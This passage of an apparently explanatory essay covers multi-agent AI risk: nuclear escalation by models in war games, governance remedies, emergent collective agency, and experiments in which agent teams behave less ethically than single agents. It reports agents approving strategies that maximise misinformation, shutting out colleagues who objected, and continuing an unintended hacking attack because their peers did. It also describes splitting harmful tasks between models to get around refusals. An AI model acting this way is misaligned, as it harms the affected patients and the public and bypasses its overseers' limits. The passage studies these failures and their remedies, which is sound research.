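| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the thirty options, even the most minimal. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

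The games also bear on Shulman's claim that capable systems would see disaster coming. The models often predicted their opponents well, but they missed some of the most important moves. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but it still predicted restraint and lost to a nuclear strike that turn. However, Shulman's argument requires only that systems recognise that a hair-trigger policy is dangerous, which is easier than predicting a rival's next move.

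Another test found much less escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Payne's games lasted about sixteen turns on average, which explains part of the difference. If the turns were independent, a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of sixteen-turn games, still far below Payne's figures. The rest of the difference may come from playing against an opponent in a game that one side has to win.

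Neither result is a direct forecast of war. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other scenario details. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, and models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. The fixed answer options may also have made the models look less willing to bargain. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

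Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For now, a more realistic danger is that leaders receive bad advice. For 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an adviser who asked only once would not see the inconsistency.

### Rules for agents with different principals

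One proposed remedy is to give every agent a unique identifier, so that others can find out who it works for and how it has behaved. Hammond and colleagues compare this with online marketplaces, where strangers trade because sellers have reputations to protect. In Anthropic's experiment with the three programmers, an identifier might have shown the agents early on that the others were colleagues with different orders. An agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but this would hurt the agent too, since it would have to carry some out.

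Shared protocols, which are rules for how agents communicate, could prevent failures like the one in the driving test. But better communication can also help agents collude, as it did in the pricing game. A protocol for markets would therefore need to let regulators see what the agents tell one another.

Limits on commitments are meant to stop the most dangerous threats. For example, governments could keep AI systems out of the nuclear chain of command. For less extreme cases, Hammond and colleagues suggest agents that can renegotiate a commitment when circumstances change, but a promise that is easier to revise is also less convincing. They also suggest forced pauses when a group of agents starts to behave erratically, like the halt in trading during the 2010 flash crash.

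Some of these ideas reappear in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution. It calls for standard agent identifiers, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and ways to report incidents before they spread. Developers may be reluctant to pay for these measures if their competitors do not, so the memo recommends using legal liability, insurance and buyers' standards to make safer behaviour worth the cost.

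## Can a group of AI systems gain abilities or aims that its members lack?

A group of AI agents could also become dangerous because its members work together well. In emergent collective agency, a group has abilities or goals that its members lack. Hammond and colleagues give the example of termites, which can build a mound as a colony but not alone.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent abilities from contributions that merely add up. They count one experiment as adding up, in which researchers split harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that accepts them. The line is hard to draw, though, because their own example of an emergent ability also splits a job among specialists. In that example, narrow tools that plan research, predict how molecules behave and synthesise chemicals could together design dangerous compounds.

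One test for group goals, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ascribe a goal to a group only if doing so helps predict what the group will do. Someone who supposes that a termite colony wants a mound can predict that it will repair a hole, whichever termites are nearby, but supposing that a single termite wants one helps predict very little. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts.

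Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes also outlast their members, but he does not treat them as agents. Competition rewards each company in the Production Web for doing its part, so the scenario doesn't require the web to have a goal. The distinction affects the remedy, because changing the conditions behind a process should stop it, whereas a group with a goal may find another way to reach it.

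In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and this was the only risk factor for which they had no case study. The closest case was a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, still lists collective abilities that no single agent has as one of the dangers of large agent populations.

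### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive candidate for an emergent ability came in September 2026, when a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The agents proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and told some groups to look for a proof and others for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.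 The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

It is hard to tell what the group added beyond more computing, because the effect of running many agents can look like a collective ability. Suppose each agent working alone had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof. If 10,000 agents worked independently, without communicating, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Using many agents also saves time, since one agent working at the same speed would need about a century to do as much work as 10,000 agents do in 88 hours.

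The agents shared ideas, but they sent only about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they presumably did most of their work between messages. OpenAI didn't report how the same model performed with the same amount of computing when the agents couldn't share anything, a comparison needed to measure what communication added. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through, and its staff chose the problem, redirected the agents and arranged much of the exchange between groups. In Anthropic's bug search, which did include a comparison, communication made little difference within the same folders.

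### Habits that form in groups

Smaller experiments make it easier to see where a group pattern comes from. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger population. With each of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter.

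Some letters won much more often than others, even when the agents started with no preference. The researchers traced this bias in a game with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, not statistically different from an even split. By the third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45.1%. As M became more common, agents that played it succeeded more often, which made it more common still.

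Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias without individual bias. That is true of agents with empty memories, but a single agent already showed the bias when given certain histories. A developer could find it by testing one agent with those histories, as the researchers did. The group amplified a slight preference into a rule that every agent followed.

These rules were sometimes easy to overturn. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, converting the rest took between 2% and 67% of the population. Critics argued that the results look the same as data leakage, in which a model repeats patterns from its training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that this criticism overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. A safety test of one agent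 with no history would have missed the bias, wherever it came from.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a game in which ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many others there are. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot, so the agents need to take different roles.

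Riedl measured *synergy*, which is information that several things provide only in combination. Suppose a bell rings only when two tossed coins land differently. Seeing one coin says nothing about whether the bell will ring, but seeing both settles it. The main test in the experiment uses this score:

*I*(*V*; *V*′) − Σ *I*(*Xₖ*; *V*′)

Here *V* is the group's error in one round, *V*′ is its error in the next, and *Xₖ* is the guess of agent *k*, adjusted for the target. *I* is how much information one quantity gives about another. The score is positive if the group's error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess gives separately. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, because shuffling removes any real coordination.

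Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the scores were higher than chance would explain. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than chance would normally produce, so the finding depends on pooling many weak results. Giving each agent a personality made the agents differ in stable ways, and adding an instruction to think about what the others might do aligned them on the target. Neither change significantly raised the success rate, although groups with both synergy and alignment did better.

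*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind before anyone claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. A positive result does not mean that the group has a useful or dangerous new ability. Riedl notes that very simple systems can also show synergy, and does not claim that the groups would outperform a single agent.

### Teams that behave worse than one agent

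The clearest evidence of a harmful group effect concerns how the systems behave. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten of the tasks asked for a consulting proposal for a business client and were based on cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. One client, for example, was a bank that wanted higher profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued that aim through discriminatory lending, which led to a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the consulting teams, agents acted as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another.

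The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and misinformation attracted more views. The second decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment cost eight times as much as sending a patient home.

An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The researchers scored the programs by their results. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows how far the teams' averages were above or below those of single agents.

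| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consulting** | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| **News** | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| **Sepsis** | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

People who evaluated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing their origin also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more of the consulting requests, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

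Much of the teams' business advantage seems to have come from accepting harms that a single agent avoided, although the teams also tried a wider range of technical approaches. In the software tasks, the business and ethical goals conflict by design, so doing worse on ethics makes it easier to do better on business. Where the ethics gap nearly closed with the newer Opus 4.5, the business advantage nearly disappeared too.

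Transcripts show how the teams came to neglect ethics. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the wider consequences. Agents working alone saw the whole task and always considered them. When some team members raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway.

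The effect does not appear in every model. Shen and colleagues found no similar gap for GPT-4.1, which scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, or for GPT-5-mini, whose teams struggled to send emails in the right format.

### Giving someone responsibility

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem comes from *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else to deal with. Teams of one project manager and eight coders built the news and sepsis programs, using five Claude models.

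The researchers asked for a sepsis program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

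With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would behave on another.

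A separate model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, the gap averaged 24 points across all five models. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced it to 4 points, which suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap. But this is a correlation, and the model that read the transcripts already had information on how each run ended. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

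Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions stressed safety. Combining two other measures worked much better. One coder became the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, and the manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work. With both measures, the sepsis teams did about as well as a single agent given an extra reminder about safety. The news teams came within a few points of an ordinary single agent, except those using Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

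The safety lead alone helped less consistently. The document alone modestly improved results on the sepsis task, apparently by making each coder more cautious, since the teams did not test more or find more problems. In consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise a team above the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so these remedies may not work as well with others.

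### A group goal or a badly run team?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Shen and colleagues' experiment to support the view that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. But Großmann concedes that none of the studies cited for this view shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

This concession is important because Christiano could reply that the members were at fault. An agent that has a better plan but approves another agent's harmful one is itself flawed, even if the flaw appears only in a team. Better training of individual agents might remove such flaws, and the results for Opus 4.5 on two of the three kinds of task give this some support. The news task, however, shows that such improvement does not always carry over to teams.

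The word "aligned" is ambiguous here too. The consulting scores measure how closely agents follow Anthropic's principles, not how well they serve the client. An agent that writes a ruthless plan for a client who cares only about profit might count as aligned in the narrow, single-system sense. Srinivasan and colleagues judge a team against the choice a single agent makes. The experiments therefore show that good conduct can disappear when agents work in teams, but not that perfectly faithful agents cause harm together.

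Agents also seem to have followed one another in a real incident. Großmann quotes from an investigation into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents recognised that the attack was unintended but carried on. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agent also cited the task being impossible, so it is unclear whether it would have stopped had it been alone.

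Dennett's test helps decide whether teams like these have goals of their own. The consulting teams come closest. When some members refused to take part, the others worked around them and finished the proposal, much as one of Critch's processes carries on without particular participants. Anyone who assumed the team wanted a profitable proposal would have predicted this. But that goal was not new, because the client had given it to the team. The team had lost an ethical constraint that its members usually respected when they worked alone, and a badly run organisation could lose it in the same way.

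Poor organisation is the better of the two explanations so far, because most of the teams improved when they had a safety lead. A group with a harmful goal of its own should resist a safety lead or find a way around one, as termites repair a damaged mound. Poor organisation may also explain why the objectors in the consulting teams failed where the safety leads succeeded. Colleagues could leave the objectors out of the emails, while a safety lead had the authority to change the work.
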